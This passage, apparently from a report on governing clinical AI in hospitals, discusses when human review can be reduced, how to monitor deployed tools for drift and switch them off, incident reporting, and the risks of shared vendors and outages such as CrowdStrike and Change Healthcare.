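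A ward has few of these advantages. Nobody counts how many times a nurse considers a sepsis score, and no registry lists the patients whose deterioration staff should have noticed sooner. Because treatment changes the outcome, a patient who gets antibiotics after a false alert may appear to have recovered from an infection, even though she had none. The same nurses look after patients in both groups of a trial and talk to each other, so what they learn from one group affects how they treat the other. The software may also be updated before a trial has enough cases.

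The biggest difference between MASAI and AI on a ward is how many reviewers remain when review is reduced. MASAI went from two readers to one, so a radiologist still read every mammogram. Most AI outputs on a ward have only one reviewer, and removing that person would leave none. The closest equivalent to MASAI is a task that two people already check, such as a drug order that a doctor signs and a pharmacist then verifies.

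### The argument that human review is nominal

Critics of human review argue that it often serves the hospital's paperwork more than the patient. They can cite the missed errors and time pressure described in the previous section. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives another reason to doubt review of diagnostic advice. It suggests that checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching one, though it presents this as a hypothesis that nobody has tested directly. If the hypothesis is right, reviewers who save a lot of time are probably not checking carefully.

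Individual reviewers also cannot detect some failures. Clinicians at hundreds of hospitals used the first Epic sepsis model without recognising that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. Each of them saw one alert at a time, and the patients it missed produced no alert. A test across many patients revealed the problem, which more careful review of each alert would not have done.

Defenders of human review can cite MASAI, where radiologists often overruled the software. In the safety analysis, the software flagged 490 examinations as extra high risk. Radiologists were instructed to recall all of these women except obvious false positives, but recalled only 189, of whom 136 had cancer. Recalling the other 301 would have increased the AI group's recalls by about a third. These radiologists had the images in front of them and could check a marked area quickly, so the example is better evidence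 about narrow visual tasks than about long written advice.

Evidence from live use of language models is harder to interpret. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial, compared the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's help with the notes of those who didn't, and a classifier could barely tell them apart. The researchers take this as compelling evidence that physicians were not copying the chatbot's content. It is good evidence against wholesale copying, but the result would be the same if physicians had ignored the chatbot, and it does not show whether they caught the chatbot's mistakes.

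Another reply is that people over-trust each other too. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they believed it came from AI or from a human expert. This result weakens the case against AI in particular, but also the case for adding a second human reviewer who can see the first one's answer.

The critics are right about unmeasured review, because a signature shows only that someone could have stopped an error, not that they would have. But a hospital does not have to respond by removing the reviewer. In the invented example, even the one-minute checks stop nearly a third of the errors, and a hospital that abolished them for being weak would stop none. A safety case should credit reviewers with the share of errors they have been shown to catch, and give them no credit if the hospital has not measured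 that share.

### Approving a reduction in review

A proposal to reduce review needs a measured baseline, a non-inferiority margin, a fallback and a stop rule. It should also specify which check would be removed and which would remain. The right-hand column below shows an invented proposal from a hospital where pharmacists verify every AI-drafted order for 20 low-risk medicines after a doctor has signed it.

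| Item | MASAI | Invented hospital |
|---|---|---|
| What goes and what remains | The second radiologist goes for scores of 1 to 9; one remains | The pharmacist's routine check goes; the doctor's remains |
| Measured baseline | About 5 cancers found per 1,000 women; 2.1% recalled | Important faults remain in 2 of every 1,000 orders after both checks |
| Non-inferiority margin | At most 20% more interval cancers | At most 1 more fault per 1,000 orders |
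| Comparison | Random assignment of each examination | Random assignment of each order; a separate pharmacist rechecks both groups the same day |
| Fallback | Standard reading if the software fails | Pharmacists check everything if data are missing or the software changes |
| Stop rule | Possible halt if detection falls to 3 per 1,000 | Stop after 20 faults in the first 5,000 orders without the routine check, or after any serious harm |

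Before changing how much review it does, the hospital has to measure what share of errors the existing checks catch when reviewers work at their normal pace. Without this baseline, it could overestimate the risk of reducing review by assuming that the checks catch everything, or overlook the risk by assuming that they catch nothing.

The committee should express the margin in terms of patients. At 400 orders a day, a margin of one extra fault per 1,000 orders allows up to one extra fault every two and a half days. Before anyone sees the results, clinicians and patient representatives should decide whether the time saved justifies the extra faults.

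The margin also determines the size of the trial. By the usual statistical standards, this trial needs about 31,000 orders in each group, which would take around five months to collect. At three minutes an order, the rechecks would take about 3,100 hours of pharmacists' time. If the routine check takes one minute, dropping it would save just under seven hours a day, so the hospital would need about 15 months to recover the time spent on rechecks. With MASAI's relative margin of 20 per cent, the trial would need about 196,000 orders in each group and take more than two and a half years. A single hospital may therefore have to share the trial with others or keep the check.

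Staff must be able to restore the old level of review on the same day. A hospital cannot do this once it has reassigned its pharmacists, even if its plan includes a fallback, so it should keep their hours available until the trial ends.

The stop rule ends the trial if faults reach 20 in the first 5,000 orders. If the fault rate stays at 2 per 1,000, the hospital would expect 10 faults in those orders, and the chance of reaching 20 is less than 1 in 200. If the rate has risen to 5 per 1,000, the rule would stop the trial about 87 per cent of the time.

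MASAI's rule was less protective, because the researchers compared detection with the limit only after 80,000 women had enrolled, three-quarters of the eventual total, and the limit allowed a fall of 40 per cent from the expected rate. They monitored the overall recall rate throughout, because a drop could have meant that radiologists were missing cancers. A hospital should choose a similar early signal, such as how often doctors correct a drafted order, and decide in advance how large a change will trigger a return to pharmacist review.

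## Monitoring a tool in use and switching it off

A tool can become less accurate after launch even if its software stays the same, because patients, treatments and record systems change. A hospital will notice this drift only if it records what the tool does, and respond quickly only if it has decided beforehand what would make it switch the tool off.

### What to log

The log needs an entry for every output. This one is invented:

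| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time and patient | 14 March, 03:10; patient number |
| Inputs as the software received them | Pulse 118, temperature 38.6°C, lactate missing |
| Version and settings | Version 2.3, threshold 20 |
| Output | Score 31, alert sent |
| Who saw it | Night nurse, 03:22 |
| Action | Nurse called the doctor at 03:24; antibiotics at 04:15 |
| Outcome | Met the Sepsis-3 definition at 06:00; went home on day six |

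The log has to record the inputs the software had at 03:10. Otherwise, a reviewer who later sees an abnormal lactate from a 02:50 blood sample may conclude that the software ignored it, even if the laboratory did not release the result until 04:30.

The log should also include errors, periods when the software produced nothing, and scores that did not trigger an alert. *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (2025) recommends time-stamped, searchable records of this kind so that investigators can reconstruct what an algorithm did, and warns that failures can otherwise spread unnoticed. For a tool that drafts text, the hospital needs to keep both the draft and the version the clinician signed. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* lists edits, overrides and later clinical actions among the evidence that human review produces.

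### What to track

| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Alert volume | Alerts a day, and alerts per 100 inpatients | It rises when patients are sicker, even if the tool is working |
| Response time | Time from alert to first clinical action | Staff can acknowledge an alert without acting on it |
| Overrides | Share of outputs staff reject, with a sample checked against the chart | The overall rate hides whether staff reject the right ones |
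| Positive predictive value (PPV) | Confirmed cases among alerts | It falls if treatment prevents the predicted event |
| Sensitivity | Flagged cases among all confirmed cases | Somebody has to find the missed cases |
| Subgroup gaps | The same measures by age, sex, race, ward and site | Small groups have few cases |
| Harm | Events to which an output contributed, per 1,000 outputs | It depends on staff recognising and reporting them |

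*Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* points out that an average can hide a local failure. Suppose a health system's smallest site has a tenth of its sepsis cases, and sensitivity there drops from 80 to 40 per cent. If sensitivity stays at 80 per cent elsewhere, the system-wide figure falls only to 76 per cent.

Language-model assistants are harder to track because a discharge summary can't be checked against a single outcome. Some hospitals use a second model as an automated judge, but a shift in scores could then come from a change in either model. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) recommends having the judge regularly re-score a fixed set of cases that clinicians have already labelled. If the judge passes 180 of 200 fixed drafts in May and 190 of the same drafts in June, the judge has changed. The fixed set can't show whether the judge still works on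 current patients, so clinicians also have to review new outputs, including some that the judge rejected.

### What causes drift

The best-documented hospital case comes from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. In April 2020 the University of Michigan paused alerts from the first Epic Sepsis Model, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, because nurses reported too many of them. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the model's alerts at Michigan and three other health systems:

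| Week, relative to the first COVID-19 case | Inpatients | Alerts a day | Alerts as a share of inpatients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| One week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

In the first week after the first case, the share of inpatients with an alert rose above its range for the previous two months. The number of alerts stayed within its range because inpatient numbers were falling, so a hospital that tracked only the number of alerts would have detected the change a week late.

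The study did not measure accuracy, so it can't show that the model got worse. Hospitals had cancelled routine surgery, and the patients who remained were sicker. Many of the alerts may have correctly identified patients who were deteriorating from a virus, for whom a response designed around bacterial sepsis was partly unsuitable. Pausing the alerts was still defensible, because nurses were receiving 43 per cent more of them than before the pandemic and had little use for the extra ones.

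Changes in clinical practice can have a similar effect. Epic's first model used antibiotic orders as an input, so a new policy of giving antibiotics sooner could have raised scores without any change in the patients.

Changes to record systems can also cause drift. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* cites revised data standards as an example and notes that correcting the technical error may be enough to restore performance. Suppose a laboratory starts reporting lactate in different units, so that a result of 2 becomes 18. Software designed for the old units will treat a near-normal result as life-threatening. A daily check of each input's average and range would detect the problem long before anyone could measure a change in accuracy.

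Finally, the software itself may change. Michigan's threshold was 6 for Epic's first model and 14 for the second, so a hospital that upgraded and kept its old threshold would probably have received far more alerts than it intended.

### How many cases it takes to detect a fall in sensitivity

Suppose a sepsis tool had a sensitivity of 80 per cent at launch, and the hospital wants to know if it falls to 65 per cent. It accepts a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm (a one-sided test, since only a fall matters) and wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real fall of that size (the test's power). The number of confirmed sepsis cases it needs is:

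n = [(1.645 × √(0.80 × 0.20) + 0.84 × √(0.65 × 0.35)) ÷ (0.80 − 0.65)]² ≈ 50

The values 1.645 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5 per cent and the 80 per cent. Smaller falls take much longer to detect:

| Sensitivity falls from 80% to | Confirmed cases needed | Hospital with 1,200 cases a year | Hospital with 60 cases a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50 | 2 weeks | 10 months |
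| 70% | 109 | 5 weeks | 22 months |
| 75% | 418 | 18 weeks | 7 years |

The hospital could investigate whenever the tool misses 15 or more of 50 cases. This would happen about 6 per cent of the time if sensitivity were still 80 per cent, and about 81 per cent of the time if it had fallen to 65 per cent. The larger hospital would run this check 26 times a year, so it would have roughly an 80 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in that time. Reaching 15 misses should therefore trigger an investigation rather than a shutdown.

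Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* that all monitoring should use formal statistical tests instead of occasional manual checks. They would test separately for changes in the data and for worse performance, because a tool can stay accurate even when it is used on different patients.

It takes two weeks for 50 cases to occur, but the hospital also has to find them, and the ones the tool missed are in the charts of patients who had no alert. The invented hospital in the section on testing admits 20,000 patients a year, of whom 1,200 have sepsis. At the tool's more sensitive threshold, about 590 patients go unflagged every two weeks, and about nine of them have sepsis. Reading all the unflagged patients' charts at 15 minutes each would take about 147 hours.

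A computer search can narrow the chart review to unflagged patients who received intravenous antibiotics, moved to intensive care or died. If that leaves 60 charts, a nurse can review them in 15 hours. The review should also include a small random sample of the other unflagged patients, because the search would miss a septic patient who recovered without treatment. A hospital that reviews only its alerts can calculate positive predictive value (PPV) but not sensitivity. If the software stopped receiving one ward's data, alerts for that ward would stop, but PPV could stay the same.

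Some outcomes are known only well after a tool makes its prediction. For a tool that predicts survival at 30 days, *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests checking its predictions against survival at five days as an early warning. For radiology software, Stanford HAI proposes a method that estimates how uncertain a model is about each scan, so staff get a signal before anyone confirms the diagnosis.

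A hospital with 60 cases a year cannot wait ten months for every check, but it can review the tool's inputs and alert counts each day and investigate every missed case as an incident. Pooling data with other hospitals would help more. Joyce and colleagues describe an American College of Radiology registry that automatically collects results from certain AI tools at many sites and reports back to each one, which can expose a trend sooner than a single site's data would.

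### Why a useful tool can appear to get worse

A tool that predicts deterioration is supposed to prompt treatment that prevents it. When that works, the patient never deteriorates, and the record shows a false alarm. In this invented example, staff act on 400 alerts and prevent 40 deteriorations:

| | If nobody had acted on the alerts | What the records show |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who deteriorate | 100 | 60 |
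| Flagged among them | 80 | 40 |
| Missed | 20 | 20 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 67% |
| PPV | 20% | 10% |

The tool predicts as well as before, but its measured sensitivity has dropped by almost as much as in the calculation above. A hospital that took this drop to mean the tool was predicting less well might switch it off, even though it was preventing 40 deteriorations.

The distortion grows as the tool becomes more useful. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) simulated a tool that raised the share of patients treated by 16 percentage points. Measured sensitivity was about 40 per cent below its true value, and measured positive predictive value was about 65 per cent below its true value.

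Their remedy is to estimate how many events the tool prevented and add them back. Suppose the alerts led staff to treat 160 patients whom they would not otherwise have treated, and other evidence suggests that treatment prevents deterioration in one in four such patients. That makes 40 prevented events, and:

Corrected sensitivity = 1 − missed ÷ (observed + prevented) = 1 − 20 ÷ (60 + 40) = 80%

The accuracy of the corrected figure depends on the estimate of the treatment's effect. If treatment helps one in eight, the figure is 75 per cent. The method also assumes one prediction per patient and a yes-or-no outcome, so it doesn't suit a sepsis score that updates every 15 minutes.

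A hospital could withhold alerts from a random group of patients to measure what happens without them, rather than estimating it, but this becomes hard to justify once the alerts are part of normal care. Tracking deaths or intensive care transfers doesn't show whether the tool is helping, because those can change for many reasons unrelated to it.

A simpler check is to track how many patients the tool misses per 1,000 it doesn't flag. The number of missed patients is 20 in both columns, because an alert that never appeared can't have prompted treatment. If measured sensitivity falls but this rate doesn't rise, successful treatment is a plausible explanation. If the rate does rise, something else is wrong, though the cause could be sicker patients rather than a worse tool.

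A sepsis tool can appear more accurate than it is, because an alert can prompt the cultures and antibiotics that make a patient count as a sepsis case.

### How often hospitals monitor their tools

*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2024, 79 per cent of US hospitals with predictive AI evaluated or monitored at least some of their models after launch, but only 58 per cent did so for most or all of them. Another 18 per cent of respondents did not know, which is a poor sign because the survey went to whoever knew most about the hospital's information technology.

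Later papers have blurred the distinction. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* says that only 58.1 per cent of hospitals monitored their tools after launch, but this leaves out hospitals that monitored a few of them. The figures also don't guarantee any minimum quality of monitoring, because the survey question covered "evaluation or monitoring", and a hospital that checked each model once, a month after launch, could answer yes.

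*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, November 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments, none of which reported a formal mechanism for continuing clinician oversight after launch. The article doesn't name the review, so readers can't check how its researchers chose the studies or what they counted as a formal mechanism.

Even if the count is right, it covers only what the studies reported. Researchers usually write such papers soon after a launch and may leave out a committee that meets every quarter. Twelve studies are also too few for a national estimate. Even if they were a random sample, finding none in 12 would still be compatible with about one deployment in five having such a mechanism. The review may have found a real gap in clinicians' involvement, since data scientists can monitor a model for years without consulting a nurse, but it can't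 support the article's statement that human oversight "vanishes" at launch.

The evidence on manufacturers is not much better. Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which 9 per cent of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a plan for surveillance after deployment. According to *From Bench to Bedside*, FDA said in draft guidance from 2025 that manufacturers should have such a plan.

Cost explains some of this. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement says that most health systems don't yet have the staff or money for comprehensive monitoring. It describes organisations that make a clinical lead, a data scientist and an IT professional jointly responsible for each model. According to Richwine and colleagues, hospitals using AI in 2025 had an average of nine of the 16 uses surveyed, so few hospitals could afford such a team for every model. Joyce and colleagues would rely on user feedback and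 periodic reviews for low-risk tools, which seems a sensible way to free staff for riskier ones such as sepsis alarms.

### Reporting incidents and recognising AI's part in them

Staff should report AI problems in the system they already use for falls and medication errors. Duke Health has added an AI flag to its ordinary safety report. According to Joyce and colleagues, when a report is flagged, an AI clinical reviewer and a monitor from the governance team join the normal investigation, alongside the tool's clinical and model owners. The reviewer records the severity, root cause and corrective steps, including for near misses, and refers serious events to AI governance leaders. Complaints that aren't safety events, such as one about a confusing screen, go into a separate repository.

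The AI box on an incident report works only if the person reporting suspects the software. Suppose a patient with sepsis gets antibiotics six hours late because the tool never alerted staff. The nurse reports a delay in recognising sepsis and leaves the AI box empty because, as far as she knows, no software was involved. For every serious event, the safety team should therefore search the logs for tools that were running on that patient, including those that produced no alert.

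The investigator can use the log to check whether the inputs were right and who saw the output, but has to ask the staff, preferably within a day or two, what they would have done without the tool. *From model failure to system harm* recommends that each report also record the software version, the user's response, the affected subgroup and, where possible, how many patients were exposed to the tool.

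In the United States, a report may then go to three outside bodies:

| Recipient | What the hospital sends | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Every suspected fault and near miss, with the version, settings and log entry | The vendor may not tell other customers |
| Patient safety organisation, a federally listed body that analyses hospitals' reports in confidence | Events and near misses | Voluntary, and the reports are not public |
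| FDA | If the tool is a regulated device, any death it may have caused or contributed to, within ten working days; serious injuries go to the manufacturer | Most non-device tools fall outside this duty |

Individual clinicians may also report to FDA but don't have to. The agency publishes device reports in MAUDE, a database it built for devices in general, and AI problems are hard to find there. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* had to search it by manufacturer and device name, and the coding scheme it applied to the reports puts AI systems and ordinary programs in the same category of software problem. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* describes screening reports by hand across several countries' databases, after automated text analysis proved too inaccurate.

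Low or zero counts in databases such as MAUDE are therefore weak evidence that a tool is safe. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found reported adverse events for only 5.2 per cent of AI devices cleared up to July 2023, a lower rate than for comparable devices without AI. The AI devices may be safer, or clinicians may be less likely to recognise when one has contributed to an injury. Nobody can tell without knowing how many patients each device was used on.

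### Deciding in advance when to stop

DiMe, the Digital Medicine Society, recommends an escalation plan that runs from pausing a tool to recalibrating it and then retiring it. The plan needs numbers, or staff will argue about them during the emergency. Suppose the invented hospital has hired enough nurses to use its more sensitive threshold, which produces about 13 sepsis alerts a day. Its rules might be:

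| Signal | Investigate that day | Stop the alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Data feed | Vital signs missing for 5% of inpatients | No new vital signs from any ward for 30 minutes |
| Alert volume | More than 20 or fewer than 6 in a day | More than nurses can answer, two shifts in a row |
| Missed cases | 15 of the last 50 confirmed cases | 20 of the last 50, if misses per 1,000 unflagged patients have also risen |
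| Harm | A near miss | Serious harm to which an output probably contributed |
| Software version | The vendor announces a change | The version changes without notice |

If alerts arrive at random, the volume rule will cause about 13 needless investigations a year, which is tolerable if each takes ten minutes. The extra condition in the missed-cases row prevents the hospital from stopping a tool because the treatment it prompts is working.

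Stopping a good tool also harms patients. This hospital has about 23 sepsis cases a week, and the tool flags 18 of them. If one in five flagged patients gets earlier treatment because of the alert, a needless week without it delays treatment for about four people. So the hospital should investigate quickly and, if the fault is local, stop the alerts only on the affected wards.

### Who can stop it at 3 a.m., and what replaces it

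The nurse in charge or the duty manager should be able to stop a tool at any hour without asking the committee. They can't do this at night if only two analysts can change the setting and both are off duty. The hospital needs an on-call person with the right access, one telephone number, and a drill that measures the time from the call to the tool's last alert. Restarting can wait until morning and should need the clinical owner's approval.

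Some stops can be automatic. Liu and Liu propose separate software for supervising agents. It would record every restriction it imposed, along with the trigger and the rule's version. They would test separately whether the software detects the problem, enforces the restriction and reaches a responsible person, because any one of these can fail while the others work.

When a hospital switches off a sepsis tool, the most immediate danger is that staff don't know it is off. A nurse who is used to alerts may take their absence as a sign that her patients are well. Every affected screen should carry a notice, and the nurse in charge should get a list of patients with unanswered alerts. Until the tool returns, nurses can score vital signs by hand at set times, using a simple rule like those hospitals relied on before. Such rules have a weak record of improving outcomes, but using them means that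 someone still looks at every patient. Staff also need to practise them, since few will remember a paper score they last used two years ago.

If an agent stops with work unfinished, such as 30 test results to follow up, each item needs a named person to take it over. Liu and Liu would consider the handover complete only when that person has confirmed the patient's situation and accepted responsibility, because acknowledging an alert doesn't show that they have done either.

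When a hospital stops using a prediction tool, it should keep the tool running in silent mode if the fault allows. It can then test a repair on live data and compare the new results with the launch figures before any clinician sees another alert. Some tools will fail this test. According to *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare*, certain models will deteriorate beyond repair or become obsolete as practice changes. If a tool fails, the committee should check that no other software still uses its scores, then withdraw its authorisation and remove it from the inventory.

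## Managing dependence on shared vendors

A hospital's suppliers can switch off, change or break a tool it uses, sometimes without warning. Because a few companies supply most hospitals, one mistake can affect hundreds of them. A fault that affects many hospitals or functions at once because they share a component is called a common-mode failure.

### The layers beneath one tool

Microsoft's Dragon Copilot, which grew out of a product called DAX Copilot, records a consultation and drafts the note. A doctor who uses it inside Epic's record system sees one product, but at least six services have to work before her draft appears:

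| Layer | What it does | Supplier in this example | What she sees if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record system | Holds the chart and receives the note | Epic | No chart |
| AI tool | Records the visit and prepares the draft | Microsoft | No draft, or a late one |
| Language model | Writes the text | OpenAI, through Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service | No draft, or a late one |
| Cloud | Runs the software | Microsoft Azure | No draft, and perhaps no log-in |
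| Identity service | Confirms who is logging in | Microsoft, for the tool | A log-in error |
| Network | Connects the ward to all of these | The hospital and its equipment makers | Everything is slow or missing |

A hospital may have contracts only with Epic and Microsoft, in which case it relies on Microsoft to tell it when OpenAI changes its model.

Some dependencies are harder to find because they are indirect. According to an opinion article in MedCity News (2026), a cloud failure in October 2025 also hit organisations that did not use the failed service directly, because their software relied on other cloud functions that slowed down or stalled. A hospital therefore has to ask each vendor what its tool runs on. For every layer, the hospital's map should list the supplier, an emergency contact and everything else that depends on that layer. If the sepsis alert, the order assistant and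 the staff messaging system share a log-in service, one failure disables all three, and the hospital loses its usual way of telling staff about the problem.

### Market shares and bundled AI

At the end of 2025, 43.7 per cent of US acute care hospitals, with 56.9 per cent of the beds, used Epic's electronic health record system. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic grows EHR footprint among small health systems* reports these figures from KLAS, which researches hospital software. Oracle Health, formerly Cerner, had 21.9 per cent of hospitals, Meditech 14.7, TruBridge 7.6 and Altera 2.9. The sum of the squared shares, the usual index of concentration, is about 2,670. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

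Epic gained 77 hospitals during the year, many of them from organisations leaving Oracle, which lost a net 56. The counts are approximate. Oracle declined to give KLAS Research a list of its new contracts, and the firm's *Uncertainty on Multiple Fronts Slowed EHR Purchases* (2026) warns that its tally may miss some of them, particularly at small hospitals.

The cloud layer is concentrated too. Amazon Web Services (AWS) has about 30 per cent of the world market, followed by Microsoft and Google, according to Built In's *AWS Went Down* (2025). Two hospitals with different record vendors may also depend on the same language model. KLAS's market shares would not show this, because they cover record systems and not the language models that hospitals' tools use.

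Record vendors now include a good deal of AI with their main product. Epic supplies its sepsis model and other risk scores, and in August 2025 it announced assistants for clinicians, patients and billing staff, as well as its own note-drafting tool. The venture fund Rock Health had expected the note-drafting tool. In *Disrupting the disruptor*, the fund described record vendors moving into a market that start-ups had created, and noted that Oracle had built voice documentation and coding into its newest record system. In September 2026, Oracle unveiled a cancer record with built-in AI and decision support (Kobus-McAllister, 2026, *Oracle Unveils New Oncology EHR With Embedded AI*). Oracle is also working on agents that extract details from incoming referrals, route them and prepare them for a clinician's review (Josephson, 2026, *AI governance has to follow the work*).

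A hospital doesn't have to get its AI from the vendor of its record system. Bruce (2026) reports in *Larry Ellison’s AI pitch to Epic hospitals* that Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, used a keynote speech on 27 October 2026 to offer Oracle's AI modules to hospitals that run Epic. A hospital that accepted would depend less on Epic's AI, but it would still need Epic's record system and would have another supplier whose failure could stop the tool.

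### What hospitals gain and lose by sharing a supplier

Nurses can use a tool from the record vendor in the chart they already have open, without a second log-in, and the vendor can test changes to the record system and the tool together. When the record system and the tool come from different suppliers, someone has to work out which supplier caused a failure. For six days from 28 April 2026, some Epic customers received their Dragon Copilot notes late, and Microsoft and Epic had to search for the cause together, according to IsDown's *DAX/Dragon Copilot for Epic Impact* (2026), a copy of the vendor's status notices.

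Using one vendor for several tools also saves money. If a legal and security review takes 80 staff hours for each new vendor, ten tools from ten vendors would take 800 hours before anyone had tested whether the tools work. Each vendor that holds patient data gives attackers another way in, and a large vendor can afford more security staff than a start-up or a hospital.

Without a shared system, small hospitals may have no tool at all. The Community Connect program lets them use Epic's system without paying for their own installation, and seven standalone hospitals chose it in 2025. Cascade Medical Center, a critical access hospital in Idaho, got Epic through OCHIN, a nonprofit collaborative, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals going live on Epic in 2026, by state* (2026). KLAS found that small hospitals want a wide range of functions that a small staff can run.

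A widely used tool is also easier to study. Researchers at several health systems tested Epic's sepsis models because so many hospitals had them. Outside researchers may never test a model that only one hospital uses.

The main drawback of relying on one supplier is that the hospital may be unable to leave. A vendor has little reason to grant better terms to a customer that can't go elsewhere. In KLAS's sample of Oracle Health customers, 30 per cent said that Oracle was not part of their long-term plans. Another 35 per cent either might leave or said that "they want to leave but can't". KLAS combines those two groups, so the share that feels trapped is unclear.

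Bundling also lets a tool spread before there is much evidence for it, as Epic's first sepsis model did. A hospital that gets a tool with its record system may never compare it with a competitor's, especially if the vendor turns the bundled tool on by default.

The argument for sharing a vendor is strongest for the record system, because a common record has large benefits and staff notice within minutes when the system fails. The argument is much weaker for a predictive model whose errors nobody on the ward can see. Every hospital may trust such a model because so many others do.

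### The same error in every hospital

The best-known shared error predates language models. In a 2019 paper in *Science*, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied commercial software that selected patients for care-management programmes. These programmes give people with complex illnesses extra nursing help and easier access to appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this kind assessed about 200 million Americans a year.

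The software predicted how much each patient's care would cost and treated high cost as a sign of high need. But the health system spent about $1,800 less a year on a Black patient than on an equally ill White patient, so Black patients got lower scores. Among patients who scored above the 97th percentile and so qualified automatically, Black patients had 26 per cent more chronic illnesses than White patients. If the software had treated equally ill patients equally, the Black share of that group would have risen from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

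The software predicted costs fairly well, so a hospital that checked it against costs would have found nothing wrong. To find the error, it would have had to compare the scores with a different outcome, such as the number of chronic illnesses. Anyone who tests a shared model should therefore choose at least one outcome the vendor did not use.

The developer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. It then worked with the researchers to try a prediction target that combined costs with illness, which cut the bias by 84 per cent. With shared software, a developer can correct one model for every customer. If the hospitals had built their own models, each would have had to find the problem itself.

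An invented example separates the size of the risk from its shape. Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance each year of developing a serious fault, and 100 hospitals either have separate models that fail independently or share one:

| | 100 separate models | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of hospitals affected in a year | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that no hospital is affected | 37% | 99% |
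| Chance that five or more are affected | 0.3% | 1% |
| Chance that all 100 are affected | Practically zero | 1% |

The expected number of hospitals with a fault each year is 100 × 0.01 = 1 in both columns. With separate models, at least one hospital has a fault in nearly two years out of three. A shared model has no fault in 99 years out of 100, but in the other year the fault affects every hospital. A good record is weak evidence that a shared model is safe, because even a model with this level of risk has a 90 per cent chance of going ten years without a fault.

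Simultaneous failures can do more harm than separate ones because nearby hospitals can't take each other's patients and all of them call the same support line. If a simultaneous failure does twice as much harm at each hospital, the shared model is safer only when its yearly fault risk is below 0.5 per cent. A large vendor might achieve that with better testing, and it might hear about a fault sooner because 100 hospitals can report it. There is little evidence on the size of these effects.

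Assistants bought from different companies can still fail together. If 20 vendors build their assistants on one language model, a fault in that model could affect all their customers.

### Outages in hospitals since 2024

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers around the world. Fierce Healthcare's *CrowdStrike IT outage disrupted digital services at hundreds of hospitals, study estimates* describes a study in *JAMA Network Open* that found disruption at at least 759 US hospitals, about a third of those it examined. Of the 1,098 services that failed, 239 dealt directly with patients, 169 supported hospital operations, 58 supported research, and the other 632 fell into none of these groups. More than half of the services were back within six hours.

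The researchers scanned hospitals' services from the internet, so they could not see most internal equipment or tell whether any patient was harmed. CrowdStrike objected that the researchers had not confirmed which of the affected networks ran its software, and that Microsoft's cloud had a separate outage at about the same time. Both points make it harder to know how much of the disruption CrowdStrike caused, but a hospital planning for outages needs to know the total disruption more than its cause.

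Change Healthcare, a UnitedHealth subsidiary, handled insurance claims and pharmacy transactions for much of the country. In February 2024 criminals used stolen credentials to enter its systems through a remote-access service that did not require a second form of identification, and the company disconnected its systems. An American Hospital Association survey of nearly 1,000 hospitals in March found that 94 per cent had suffered financially and 74 per cent reported direct effects on patient care, such as delays in authorising treatment. The association was then seeking federal help for its members, but the scale of the disruption is hard to dispute. The attack also weakens the argument that large suppliers are more secure, because one weak point at a large company can expose all its customers.

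Record systems also fail, as they did on 23 April 2025, when Oracle engineers doing maintenance deleted storage that a key database needed. Hospitals run by Community Health Systems went back to paper for five days, according to NBC Miami. Fierce Healthcare's *After accidental deletion brought down EHRs, CHS says hospitals' downtime nearly over* counts 39 hospitals, while Becker's Hospital Review's *CHS’ Oracle systems restored after outage* counts 45. The company said the outage had "no material impact" on care but published no measurements with that statement. Seven weeks earlier, six Veterans Affairs hospitals had lost their Oracle record system for about five and a half hours, according to TechRadar's *Major Oracle outage hits US Federal health record systems*.

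The AWS failure of 20 October 2025 affected customers of competing record vendors. A digital chief at one English hospital trust said at least ten National Health Service sites with Oracle systems were using downtime procedures that morning (Digital Health News, *AWS outage causes disruption to patient care across NHS sites*, 2025). Tufts Medicine in Boston, which runs Epic on AWS, had slowdowns on several platforms but said they never compromised care (Becker's Hospital Review, *AWS outage disrupts Tufts Medicine; other health systems unaffected*). Nine days later, a Microsoft cloud outage interfered with log-ins to Epic's patient portal (Becker's Hospital Review, *Microsoft cloud outage affects MyChart*).

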